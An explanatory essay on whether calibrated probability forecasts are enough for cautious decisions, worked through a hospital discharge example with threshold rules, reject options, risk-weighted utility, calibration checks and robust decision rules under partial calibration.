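# Do calibrated probabilities suffice for conservative decisions under uncertainty?

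## What do "calibrated" and "conservative" mean?

A probability forecaster is calibrated if events occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply. For example, it rains on 30% of the days to which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), took this example from American weather services, which already issued such probabilities routinely. Machine-learning models now produce probabilities for medical diagnoses and much else, and people act on them.

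"Conservative" describes how someone acts, and it has no single definition. A doctor who keeps a patient in hospital because a mistake would be terrible is conservative, and so is a statistician who discounts a promising treatment because only nine people have tried it. These are different kinds of caution, and a probability that helps the doctor may be of little use to the statistician.

### Outcomes, actions and costs

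An outcome is a fact that the decision-maker does not control and does not yet know, such as whether it will rain. A forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An action is something the decision-maker can do. Its utility under a given outcome is a number that measures how good the result is, and a loss or cost is a utility with the sign reversed. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities under the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

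The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking it is the better choice, because its expected utility is 5 and that of leaving it is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for taking it, 2 for leaving it in rain and 8 for leaving it in sunshine. Their order is the same, but leaving it is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. The decision therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, and a forecast doesn't include those sizes.

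The action with the highest expected utility, if one takes the forecast as true, is the best response to that forecast.

Now consider a clinic that must discharge a patient or keep the patient overnight. The costs are these:

| | Patient is ill | Patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 100 | 0 |
| Keep | 4 | 4 |

The unit of loss is arbitrary, since multiplying every loss by the same factor changes no decision. The forecast probability of illness is 0.03. The losses determine a threshold probability above which keeping the patient is best and below which discharging them is best.

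The figure of 0.03 is itself an average over an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task. The five models in this ensemble give the patient probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. Four are below the average, and one is more than three times as high. The ensemble spread is how much the models disagree about a case.

### Calibration

For a yes-or-no event the definition is short. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a predictor perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever gives, the event occurs in a fraction v of the cases that receive v. In symbols, P(ill | forecast = v) = v. Suppose the clinic's forecaster gives only four different values, and 10,000 patients have passed through:

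| Forecast of illness | Patients | Of whom ill | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 160 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 400 | 200 | 50% |

This forecaster is calibrated, but real counts would vary by chance. Even with perfect calibration, if patients fall ill independently of one another, the second row would usually show between about 71 and 109 ill patients. When forecasts take many different values, few patients share the same one, so analysts have to group them. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* describes the usual procedure, which is to sort patients into tenths by predicted risk and plot the observed rate in each tenth against the average forecast.

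A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing one patient from another. In the table, 500 of 10,000 patients are ill, so a forecaster who gives every patient 0.05 is also calibrated. Dawid makes this point about a weather forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain, and Gopalan and Hu repeat it for machine learning. The same patient can therefore receive 0.03 from one calibrated forecaster and 0.05 from another. The two numbers do not contradict each other, because they are frequencies in different groups.

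A forecast can also be calibrated for a group but wrong for some of its members. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 patients at 0.03 have had an organ transplant, and that 36 of them (12%) are ill, against 54 (2%) of the other 2,700. The forecast is still calibrated, because 90 of the 3,000 are ill, but it is far too low for the transplant patients. Calibration concerns only the risk among people with the same forecast. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* points out that this can differ from the risk among people with the same characteristics.

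With more than two outcomes, full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right together. If the clinic separates mild from grave illness, a forecast might be 0.97 well, 0.02 mildly ill and 0.01 gravely ill. Among all patients who receive exactly these three numbers, 97% must be well, 2% mildly ill and 1% gravely ill. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, calls this distribution calibration. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) uses the term auto-calibration, and other authors call it joint, canonical or strong calibration. Clinical statisticians, however, call the yes-or-no definition above "moderate" calibration and reserve "strong" for forecasts that are right for every combination of patient characteristics, including transplant status.

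Full calibration becomes harder to check as the number of outcomes grows. In whole percentages, there are 101 possible forecasts for two outcomes, 5,151 for three and about four trillion for ten, and each forecast defines its own group of cases. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, note that the data needed to calibrate an existing forecaster without harming its accuracy grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. This is why there are many weaker kinds of calibration. The most common tests only the probability of the most likely outcome. For this patient, it would test the 0.97 for "well" but not how the remaining 0.03 is divided between "mild" and "grave". *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns of this gap in safety-critical work, where unlikely outcomes may have severe consequences.

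### Four meanings of "conservative"

At least four different practices go by this name.

A decision-maker may take the safe action because one error is far worse than the other. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, getting wet is a loss of 0.9 and carrying an umbrella unnecessarily is a loss of 0.1, so it is best to carry one whenever the chance of rain is 10% or more. Someone who does so looks timid on many dry days but is only minimising average loss.

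Someone else may want an acceptable result with high probability and care less about the average. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) fixes a tolerated risk, say 5%, and ranks actions by the level of utility that each reaches or exceeds with 95% probability. In finance, this quantity is called value at risk.

A decision-maker can also be cautious about the probabilities themselves. If they have several probability models and cannot tell which is right, they can calculate each action's expected utility under every model and choose the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

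The remaining practice comes from learning from past data, where an option that has rarely been tried can look best by luck. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) subtracts a penalty from each option's estimated value, and the penalty shrinks as the number of trials grows. It then picks the option with the highest result, called the lower confidence bound. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this principle "pessimism (or conservatism)".

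These meanings are easy to confuse, even within one research group. The same four researchers at the University of Pennsylvania wrote both 2025 papers by Kiyani and colleagues. In the paper on conformal prediction, a method for building sets of outcomes with guaranteed reliability, "conservative" is associated with high-probability guarantees. In the paper on partially calibrated forecasts, the conservative decision-maker prepares for the worst probability distribution compatible with what is known about the forecaster's calibration. Both usages are reasonable, but the two rules need different inputs. A lower confidence bound needs another input, the amount of data behind each estimate. The number 0.03 alone doesn't show how many patients it is based on, or that one model in five gave 0.10.

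### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even if the clinic knew the right probability for this patient, meaning the frequency of illness among all patients with the same recorded characteristics, it would not know whether this patient is ill. The literature calls this remaining uncertainty aleatoric. Uncertainty about which probability is right is called epistemic, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain in one case that the chance of rain is 50%, but in another may have too little data to be confident in her best estimate of 20%.

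The patient's 0.03 could arise in either way. If all five models had given 0.03, the clinic would have the same average but no sign of doubt about it. The average expected cost of discharge would also be the same. The five models put it at 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10, which averages to 3, and five models that agreed on 0.03 would each put it at 3. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* acknowledges that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent who is forced to decide. The source does matter if the agent goes by the worst model, whose figure is 10 when the models disagree and 3 when they all give 0.03.

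The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clean than the names suggest. A blood test might split the patients at 0.03 into a large group at almost no risk and a small group at high risk, in which case part of what looked like chance was missing information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms have caused confusion in machine learning, and that researchers should derive measures of uncertainty from a particular decision and its losses. Dawid had earlier argued that speaking of the "true" probability of rain on a given day requires a collection of days identical in all relevant respects, and he doubted that forecasters would agree on which days those are. Calibration avoids this problem because it only compares forecasts with what happened, but rules that guard against a wrong probability have to assume that there is a right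 one.

A credal set can express epistemic uncertainty. It is a set of probability distributions that the decision-maker treats as possibly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one opinion. Its standard example is an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, and that of drawing blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

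Such sets often come from an ensemble, as *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) notes. Averaged with equal weights, the clinic's five models give a probability of 0.03. Treated as a credal set, they give only a range from 0.01 to 0.10, with no basis for considering one value in it more credible than another. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) argues that this is an advantage, because weights bring in assumptions that a person who lacks knowledge is not entitled to make. But the best action can differ from model to model, and then the clinic needs a further rule to choose.

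A prediction set contains outcomes, whereas a credal set contains distributions. Dawid's weather forecasters gave a prediction set when they forecast a 75% probability that the day's maximum temperature in Denver would be between 63 and 67 °F. A prediction set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true outcome, and 75% intervals like this one are calibrated if 75% of them include the actual temperature.

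### Sufficient for what?

Each of these properties holds for some population of cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to fit or check a forecaster and the cases it is later used on. Simeone separates two forms. The outcomes may change in frequency, as when influenza makes illness more common among the clinic's patients, or the evidence may change, as when a new laboratory instrument gives different readings for the same illness. A table like the one above, compiled last summer, does not show whether a forecast of 0.03 still matches a frequency of 3% after either change.

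*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes moderate calibration as the level at which "non-harmful decision-making is guaranteed". Many people who ask for calibrated models have something like this in mind. In their paper on conformal prediction, Kiyani and colleagues say that calibration is the right way to express uncertainty for decision-makers who maximise expected utility, and that the best policy for them, among those that use only the forecast, is to act as if it were correct. A clinic that wants a bad result in no more than 5% of cases, or protection against the one model that gave 0.10, has a goal other than maximising expected utility.

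A forecast suffices for a decision rule if someone who knows only the forecast and the costs can carry out the rule and obtain its guarantee. Whether it suffices depends on which rule the clinic follows and whether its forecast is fully calibrated or calibrated only in some weaker sense. It also depends on whether the calibration holds for the patients the clinic now has to discharge or keep, or only for those on whom someone once checked it.

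## When does a calibrated probability of error justify caution?

If a patient's probability of illness is p, discharging the patient has an expected loss of 100p, while keeping the patient has a loss of 4 whether or not they are ill. Keeping the patient is therefore better when p is above 4/100, or 0.04. At a forecast of 0.03, the expected losses are 3 for discharge and 4 for keeping, so the clinic should discharge the patient.

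If the loss from a missed illness is instead 1,000, the threshold for keeping the patient falls to 0.004. At a probability of 0.03, discharge has an expected loss of 30, so the clinic should keep the patient even though the forecast has not changed. Whether a 3% chance of error justifies caution therefore depends on how large a loss the error would cause.

### The threshold in medicine and in pattern recognition

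Doctors call this calculation the threshold model. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In the clinic, keeping an ill patient reduces the loss from 100 to 4, so B is 96. Keeping a well patient raises it from 0 to 4, so H is 4. The threshold is therefore 1/25, or 0.04, as before.

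The formula can also be used to infer the relative losses from a threshold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* calculates that a doctor who refers samples for expert review once the risk of cancer reaches 5% treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. At a threshold of 30%, the ratio is about 2.3.

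Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians have not used the model widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those at which doctors act. They suggest double counting as one reason for the gap. Suppose that half of the ill patients who go home come to harm, at a loss of 200 each. The loss of 100 for a missed illness is then already an average over all ill patients who go home, harmed or not. A clinic that multiplied it by the probability of harm, 0.015, instead of the probability of illness, 0.03, would apply the one-half chance of harm twice and get an expected loss of 1.5 instead of 3.

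Engineers have an equivalent rule, from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for machines that may decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for the case where a wrong classification has a loss of 1, a right one has no loss, and declining has a loss of c, which is less than 0.5. The machine should choose the most probable class if the probability of error is below c, and otherwise decline. Discharging a patient is like classifying them as healthy, and keeping them is like declining. Dividing the clinic's losses by 100 gives c = 0.04, the same threshold as before.

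Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With c = 0.2, the machine makes the same choice at a probability of 0.88 as at 0.96. The clinic likewise discharges at both 0.01 and 0.03, so some errors in a forecast don't change a particular decision.

Chow's rule can work from the probability of error alone because all errors cost the same. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) states this condition explicitly. If some errors are worse than others, the machine has to compare the expected loss of its best classification with the cost of declining. Suppose that sending a mildly ill patient home costs 20 and sending a gravely ill one home costs 1,000. Two patients each have a 3% chance of being ill:

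| | Mildly ill | Gravely ill | Expected loss of discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.020 | 0.010 | 10.4 |
| Second patient | 0.029 | 0.001 | 1.58 |

The clinic should keep the first patient and discharge the second, even though a prediction of "well" is equally likely to be wrong for both. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the clinic generally needs the probability of each one.

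### Why no other use of the forecast does better

The calculation so far assumed the forecast was true. A calibrated forecast is right only on average among the patients who receive it, but that is enough to make the best response to it optimal among all rules that use only the forecast. Gopalan and Hu prove this for two outcomes, and a short argument extends the result to any number.

Take all cases with the same forecast q, which gives outcome y the probability q(y). A rule that sees only the forecast cannot tell these cases apart, so it takes the same action a in all of them. Because the forecaster is fully calibrated, outcome y occurs in a fraction q(y) of the group. The average utility of action a in the group is therefore

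Σ q(y) u(a, y), summed over all outcomes y.

This is also the expected utility of a if one takes the forecast as true. The best response is by definition the action with the highest expected utility, so no other action does better in this group. The same is true in every other group, so no other rule does better overall. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it produces an average of such sums, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

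The clinic's 10,000 patients show the result in numbers:

| Forecast of illness | Patients | Total loss if the clinic discharges them | Total loss if it keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 6,400 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 20,000 | 1,600 |

The best response is to discharge the patients at 0.01 and 0.03 and keep the others, for a total loss of 22,000. Keeping everyone would lose 40,000, and discharging everyone would lose 50,000. A more cautious clinic that also kept the patients at 0.03 would lose 25,000, which is 3,000 more than necessary even by the loss it assigns to a missed illness.

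Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, describe two guarantees, "no surprises" and "no regrets", for anyone who acts on a calibrated forecast in this way. No surprises means that the average loss is what the forecasts imply. Before it knows any outcomes, the clinic can calculate the figure of 22,000 from its forecasts and predict that 140 of the 8,000 patients it discharges will be ill. Chow's paper has an early version of this guarantee, a way to calculate a machine's error rate from the rate at which it declines. No regrets means that no other rule based on the forecast would have had a lower average loss. Neither guarantee covers how a particular patient will fare.

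Conversely, if the best response is optimal for every possible set of actions and losses, the forecaster must be calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues credit this characterisation to Foster and Vohra. For example, suppose that 5% of the patients with a forecast of 0.03 are ill. A clinic with a threshold of 0.04 discharges them at an average loss of 5, when keeping them would give a loss of 4. Whenever a forecast differs from the true frequency, a decision-maker whose threshold lies between the two makes the wrong choice.

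A decision-maker with different costs may still choose correctly. If a missed illness cost only 40, the threshold would be 0.10, and the clinic would be right to discharge these patients whether their risk was 3% or 5%. However, it would underestimate its average loss, which would be 2 (5% of 40) rather than the 1.2 it expected (3% of 40).

### Caution in the losses or in the probabilities

These results support having the forecaster report honest probabilities and the decision-maker put all caution into the losses. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to combine the probability of each class with a table of losses and choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss. A clinic that is especially worried about missing illnesses can raise the 100 in its table to whatever figure it thinks right. The proof above still applies with the new losses.

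Alternatively, a forecaster might report 0.05 instead of 0.03 "for safety", which would take the patient over the threshold. The expected loss of discharge would then appear to be 0.05 × 100 = 5. The clinic would get the same figure from the honest forecast by raising the loss of a missed illness to 167, since 0.03 × 167 ≈ 5. For one clinic making one decision, the two adjustments have the same effect.

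Raising the forecast probability and raising the loss have different effects when someone else uses the forecast. A hospital manager planning beds for the 3,000 patients at 0.03 should expect 90 ill patients, but the adjusted forecast implies 150. A doctor who uses the adjusted forecast after raising her loss for a missed illness to 167 applies the same caution twice, as if that loss were 278. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, so a forecaster cannot choose one adjustment that suits them all.

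A higher probability is not always the safer one to report. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy. Overstating the probability of malaria leads to more precautionary treatment, while overstating the probability of cancer leads to toxic treatment for more people who don't have it. Whoever sets the losses can account for this difference, but a forecaster can't without knowing how others will use the number.

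This is a strong case for leaving a calibrated forecast alone, but it assumes that the decision-maker fears the outcome. Someone who raises 0.03 to 0.05 because they doubt the number itself can't represent that doubt with a larger loss for missed illness.

### Can utilities express every kind of risk aversion?

Economists usually represent caution in the utility function. *What is risk aversion* illustrates this orthodox treatment with a choice between $50 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $100. The treatment models someone who prefers the certain $50 as gaining less utility from each extra dollar than from the one before.

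The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that this leaves out some reasonable caution. In her view a rational person may care about "global" properties of an option, such as its worst possible outcome, as well as the value and probability of each outcome separately. Her main evidence includes a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets it out as four bets:

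| Chance | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | OK | OK | Bad | Bad |
| 10% | OK | Good | OK | Good |
| 1% | OK | Bad | OK | Bad |

For example, "Bad" could mean winning nothing, "OK" winning $1 million and "Good" winning $5 million. Most people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is certain, and L4 to L3, because neither is certain. No utilities produce both preferences. If the utility of Bad is 0, preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.11 × u(OK) to be greater than 0.10 × u(Good), and preferring L4 to L3 requires 0.11 × u(OK) to be less than 0.10 × u(Good).

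Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function r that describes the person's attitude to risk. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each successive improvement in utility multiplied by r(P), where P is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(P) = P, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², uncertain improvements count for less. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Bad, OK and Good, this second choice of r gives L1 a value of 1 against 0.99 for L2, and L4 a value of 0.02 against 0.012 for L3, which matches most people's preferences.

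In the clinic, discharging the patient has a worst outcome of −100 and a 0.97 chance of an outcome 100 better than that. With r(P) = P², the value of discharge is −100 + 0.97² × 100 = −5.91, which is worse than the −4 of keeping the patient. The clinic therefore keeps the patient, whereas under expected utility it would have discharged them given the same forecast and table of losses.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can by describing outcomes more finely. Being left with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million may be worse than being left with nothing after a long shot, and if the two have different utilities, the Allais preferences are no longer inconsistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further, writing that any behaviour fits expected utility if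 utility covers everything a person ultimately cares about.

Such a redescription would make the clinic's loss from a missed illness depend on how likely the illness was. At a 3% risk, the risk-weighted value of discharge is −5.91, which the orthodox theory would give if the loss were 197. At a 10% risk, the value is −19, which corresponds to a loss of 190. The clinic could therefore no longer use one table of losses for every forecast. Buchak rejects such wholesale redescriptions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, her reply to criticisms by Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, she maintains her original claims but accepts that the criticisms bring out some disadvantages of her theory.

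One difficulty is that, with the same attitude to risk, the clinic would keep each of the 3,000 patients at 0.03 when it considers them one at a time but discharge them all when it considers them together. If they fall ill independently, the total loss from discharging them will be close to 9,000. Applying Buchak's formula once to this total, with the same r, gives a loss of about 9,500, well below the 12,000 for keeping them all. An epidemic that made many of them ill at once would weaken this argument, because the losses would no longer average out.

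Thoma and Weisberg (2019) make a related objection in *No escape from Allais*. They hold that Buchak's theory applies only to "grand world" decisions, whose outcomes include everything that matters to the person, and that it has trouble producing the usual Allais preferences in such decisions. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) argues that both theories are inadequate because expected utility forbids reasonable preferences, while Buchak's theory can make people averse to tossing a coin between two options they consider equally good.

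The dispute affects the decision more than the forecast. Buchak's rule uses the same probabilities as expected utility, and a fully calibrated forecaster gets the whole distribution of results right for every action within each forecast group. A clinic that applies her rule patient by patient therefore needs its losses, its function r and a calibrated forecast. According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference and denies only that it is necessary.

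### Calibration without information

The proof compared the best response only with other rules that use the same forecast, so it doesn't show that the forecast is good. If the clinic relies on the calibrated forecaster who gives all 10,000 patients the base rate of 0.05, its best response is to keep everyone, for a total loss of 40,000. That is the loss it expected, and no other rule using the same forecast would have done better. Yet the clinic with four different forecasts loses only 22,000, and one that knew who was ill would keep only those 500 patients and lose 2,000.

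An uninformative forecast can therefore make a clinic look cautious. The clinic keeps 9,500 well patients because it can't tell them from the ill ones. If the loss from a missed illness were 50, the threshold would be 0.08, and the same forecast would make the clinic look reckless, because it would discharge everyone, including all 500 ill patients.

A rule that uses information beyond the forecast can also beat the best response. Of the 3,000 patients with a forecast of 0.03, 300 had had a transplant, and 36 of those 300 were ill. Discharging these 300 costs 3,600, while keeping them costs 1,200. A doctor who keeps them because of their transplants saves 2,400, which is consistent with the theorem. The spread of the ensemble's predictions might be useful in the same way, if patients for whom the five models' predictions differ more are ill more often than others with the same average prediction.

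An experiment with a language model shows how much a more informative forecast can add. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had Qwen3-14B answer factual questions under a version of Chow's rule. With a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earned 0.15, a wrong one lost 0.85 and an abstention scored zero, so it was best to answer when the probability of being right was above 0.85. They compared two estimates of that probability for the same candidate answers, one from the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true and one from a separate selector trained on 8,000 graded answers. They calibrated both on the same 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

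On new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. The selector learned to use information that calibrating the model's own judgement had not supplied.

The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a different set of questions, scoring below a system that never answers. A best response to calibrated probabilities does at least as well on average as any rule that ignores the forecast, including never answering. So unless the low score was due to chance in the 500 test questions, the selector's probabilities were no longer calibrated. Terven and colleagues had carried over the calibration from TriviaQA without refitting it.

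### How many cases does a check need?

The clinic can rely on the two promises only if it has reason to think that its forecasts are calibrated. For the patients at 0.03, the nearest error that would change the decision is a true risk of 0.04, so the clinic needs to know the frequency to within about 0.01. With independent cases and 95% confidence, the usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,100.

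All of these patients must have a forecast of 0.03. The clinic has 3,000 such patients, enough to measure the frequency to within about 0.006. An ordinary hospital could do this check.

Checking calibration is harder when few patients share exactly the same forecast. A common summary of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between each forecast and the frequency of the event among cases that receive it. Gopalan and colleagues report that, in general, no finite sample is enough to estimate it. Gopalan and Hu illustrate its instability with two equally common types of case, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecaster who gives both types 0.5 has an error of zero. If the forecaster instead gives 0.499 to the first type and 0.501 to the second, the error jumps to almost 0.5. Grouping similar forecasts makes a check possible,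 but it tests only the average within each group, where forecasts that are too high can offset others that are too low.

Higher stakes make the problem worse by lowering the threshold. When the loss from a missed illness is 1,000, the threshold is 0.004, and the clinic has to distinguish a risk of 0.003 from one of 0.004. Measuring a frequency of 0.003 to within 0.001 takes about 11,500 cases.

When failures are very rare, the clinic may see none. If the true risk were 0.001, the chance of n independent cases without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 3,000. The clinic therefore needs about that many cases without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,700 cases.

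Assigning a large loss to catastrophe doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a catastrophe after discharge has a loss of 1,000,000, and keeping the patient still has a loss of 4. Discharge is then justified only if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.000004. A forecaster can report a smaller probability, and the proof still holds if that probability is calibrated. But the clinic would need to observe about 750,000 comparable patients without a catastrophe to support such a low probability, 75 times as many patients as in its whole table.

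## How much calibration does a decision need?

A probability of error is enough for a decision only when all errors are equally harmful. If a forecaster is 97% sure of each of two diagnoses, and missing the condition in the remaining 3% would cause a loss of 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, the expected losses from acting on the diagnoses are 0.3 and 30.

Many classifiers output only the probability of the most likely outcome, called the top-label confidence. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) worked out which decisions each kind of calibration supports. Calibration supports a decision, in their sense, if the decision-maker can correctly predict her average loss and would not do better by using the decision rule of someone with a different loss function from the same family.

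| What the forecaster gets right | Decisions it supports |
|---|---|
| The probability of the most likely outcome | Answering or declining to answer, when all errors cost the same |
| The probability of each outcome, taken separately | Judging one outcome at a time, with different costs for misses and false alarms |
| The whole list of probabilities together (full calibration) | All decisions |

The first row describes the setting of Chow's rule. A clinic that distinguishes mild from serious illness has to weigh two probabilities at once, so neither of the weaker kinds of calibration is enough.

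Full calibration would be enough, but with many outcomes nobody can collect the data to confirm it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of different forecasts the forecaster gives. With three outcomes, there are 5,151 possible forecasts in whole percentages, so checking each one on 1,000 patients would take more than five million patients.

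### Calibration against a list of tests

A more modest approach is to choose a list of tests and require the forecaster to pass only those. Each test is a function h that assigns a weight to every possible forecast. The forecaster passes if its errors, multiplied by these weights, average zero:

E[h(forecast) × (outcome − forecast)] = 0

For the clinic, the outcome is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if well. In their paper on partially calibrated forecasts, Kiyani and colleagues use the term H-calibration for calibration with respect to a set of tests, H.

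If h is 1 for every forecast, the test compares the total number of ill patients with the number the forecasts imply. If h is 1 for forecasts below 0.04 and 0 for the others, the test makes the same comparison only among patients the clinic would discharge. If H contains every possible function, passing all the tests is equivalent to full calibration.

A clinic that knows only which tests its forecaster passes does not know how often patients with a given forecast are ill. Kiyani and colleagues therefore consider every function q that is consistent with the tests, where q(v) is the true frequency of illness among patients with forecast v. The function q(v) = v, which makes every forecast exactly right, is always consistent with the tests, and usually many others are too. Their robust rule has the highest worst-case average utility across these functions.

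If the list includes every possible test, only q(v) = v remains, and the robust rule is to best respond to the forecast. If the list is empty, any frequency is possible, so the rule is to ignore the forecast and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The clinic would then keep everyone, because all the patients it discharged might be ill.

Between these extremes, Kiyani and colleagues prove that the robust rule has two steps. For a forecast v, the clinic first finds the worst-case belief q*(v), which is the value of p that minimises

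val(p) + p × [λ₁h₁(v) + … + λₖhₖ(v)].

Here val(p) is the expected utility of the best action when the true frequency is p. For the clinic, it is −100p up to p = 0.04 and −4 above that. On its own, this term would set the frequency to whatever value is worst for the clinic. The numbers λ₁ to λₖ, one for each test, rule out frequencies that would fail the tests. A computer finds these numbers by solving an optimisation problem over the whole population. The clinic then chooses the best action for q*(v) instead of for v.

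The theorem assumes that the decision-maker would maximise expected utility if she knew the true frequencies, so it doesn't cover a clinic that follows Buchak's rule or wants a guarantee for 95% of cases.

### The clinic's patient under different tests

Of the clinic's 10,000 patients, 8,000 have forecasts below the threshold of 0.04, and these forecasts imply 140 ill patients. The other 2,000 have forecasts above it, which imply 360. The average forecast is 0.05.

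Suppose the clinic knows only that its forecasts are right on average across all patients. It can then expect 500 ill patients but does not know which forecasts they received. Under the best response, the clinic discharges the 8,000 and loses 22,000 if every forecast is right. But if all 500 ill patients are among the 8,000, it loses 50,000 on them and 8,000 on the patients it keeps, for a total of 58,000. If it keeps everyone, it loses 40,000 regardless of which patients are ill.

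No rule has a better worst case than keeping everyone. In one possible reality, 5% of the patients at each forecast are ill. Each patient the clinic discharges then costs 5 on average and each one it keeps costs 4, so discharging anyone raises the total above the 40,000 it costs to keep everyone. The worst-case belief is 0.05 for every patient, so the clinic keeps the patient with a forecast of 0.03.

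The clinic would also keep every patient if its forecasts averaged 0.08 over a winter. If they averaged 0.02, the robust rule would discharge everyone, even patients with a forecast of 0.50. The rule is conservative about the clinic's average loss, which doesn't always mean taking more precautions.

Decision calibration requires forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases that share the same best response. If the clinic's forecasts meet this requirement, they are right on average below 0.04 and, separately, above it. The clinic then knows that 140 of the 8,000 patients below 0.04 are ill, and 360 of the 2,000 above it. The best response loses 140 × 100 + 2,000 × 4 = 22,000 in every reality consistent with these two averages. Any other rule loses at least 22,000 in the reality where every forecast is right, so the best response has the best possible worst case, which makes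 it minimax optimal. Kiyani and colleagues prove this for any finite number of actions and any number of outcomes.

Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration in 2021, and Kiyani and colleagues use a slightly stricter version from 2023. Earlier results for the stricter version showed only that the clinic couldn't gain by replacing one action with another in every case, for example by keeping everyone it now discharges. The newer theorem compares the best response with every rule that uses the forecasts, but only by their worst cases.

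### Why the change is abrupt

How close the robust rule comes to the best response depends on where the tests divide the forecasts, so it need not move closer gradually as the forecaster passes more tests. Suppose the clinic's forecasts are right on average in three groups: patients at 0.01, patients at 0.03 or 0.10 taken together, and patients at 0.50. Kiyani and colleagues show that with groups like these the robust rule is the best response to each group's average. The middle group has 250 ill patients among 4,600, or 5.4%, so the clinic keeps all 4,600, including those at 0.03. The clinic's total loss is 25,000.

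These three tests are less useful to the clinic than the two tests of decision calibration. They would not detect an error that put too many of the middle group's ill patients at 0.10 and too few at 0.03, and such an error changes what the clinic should do. The two decision calibration tests determine how many of the patients the clinic discharges are ill, and the loss from the best response depends only on that number. The loss is therefore certain, and further tests cannot improve its worst case.

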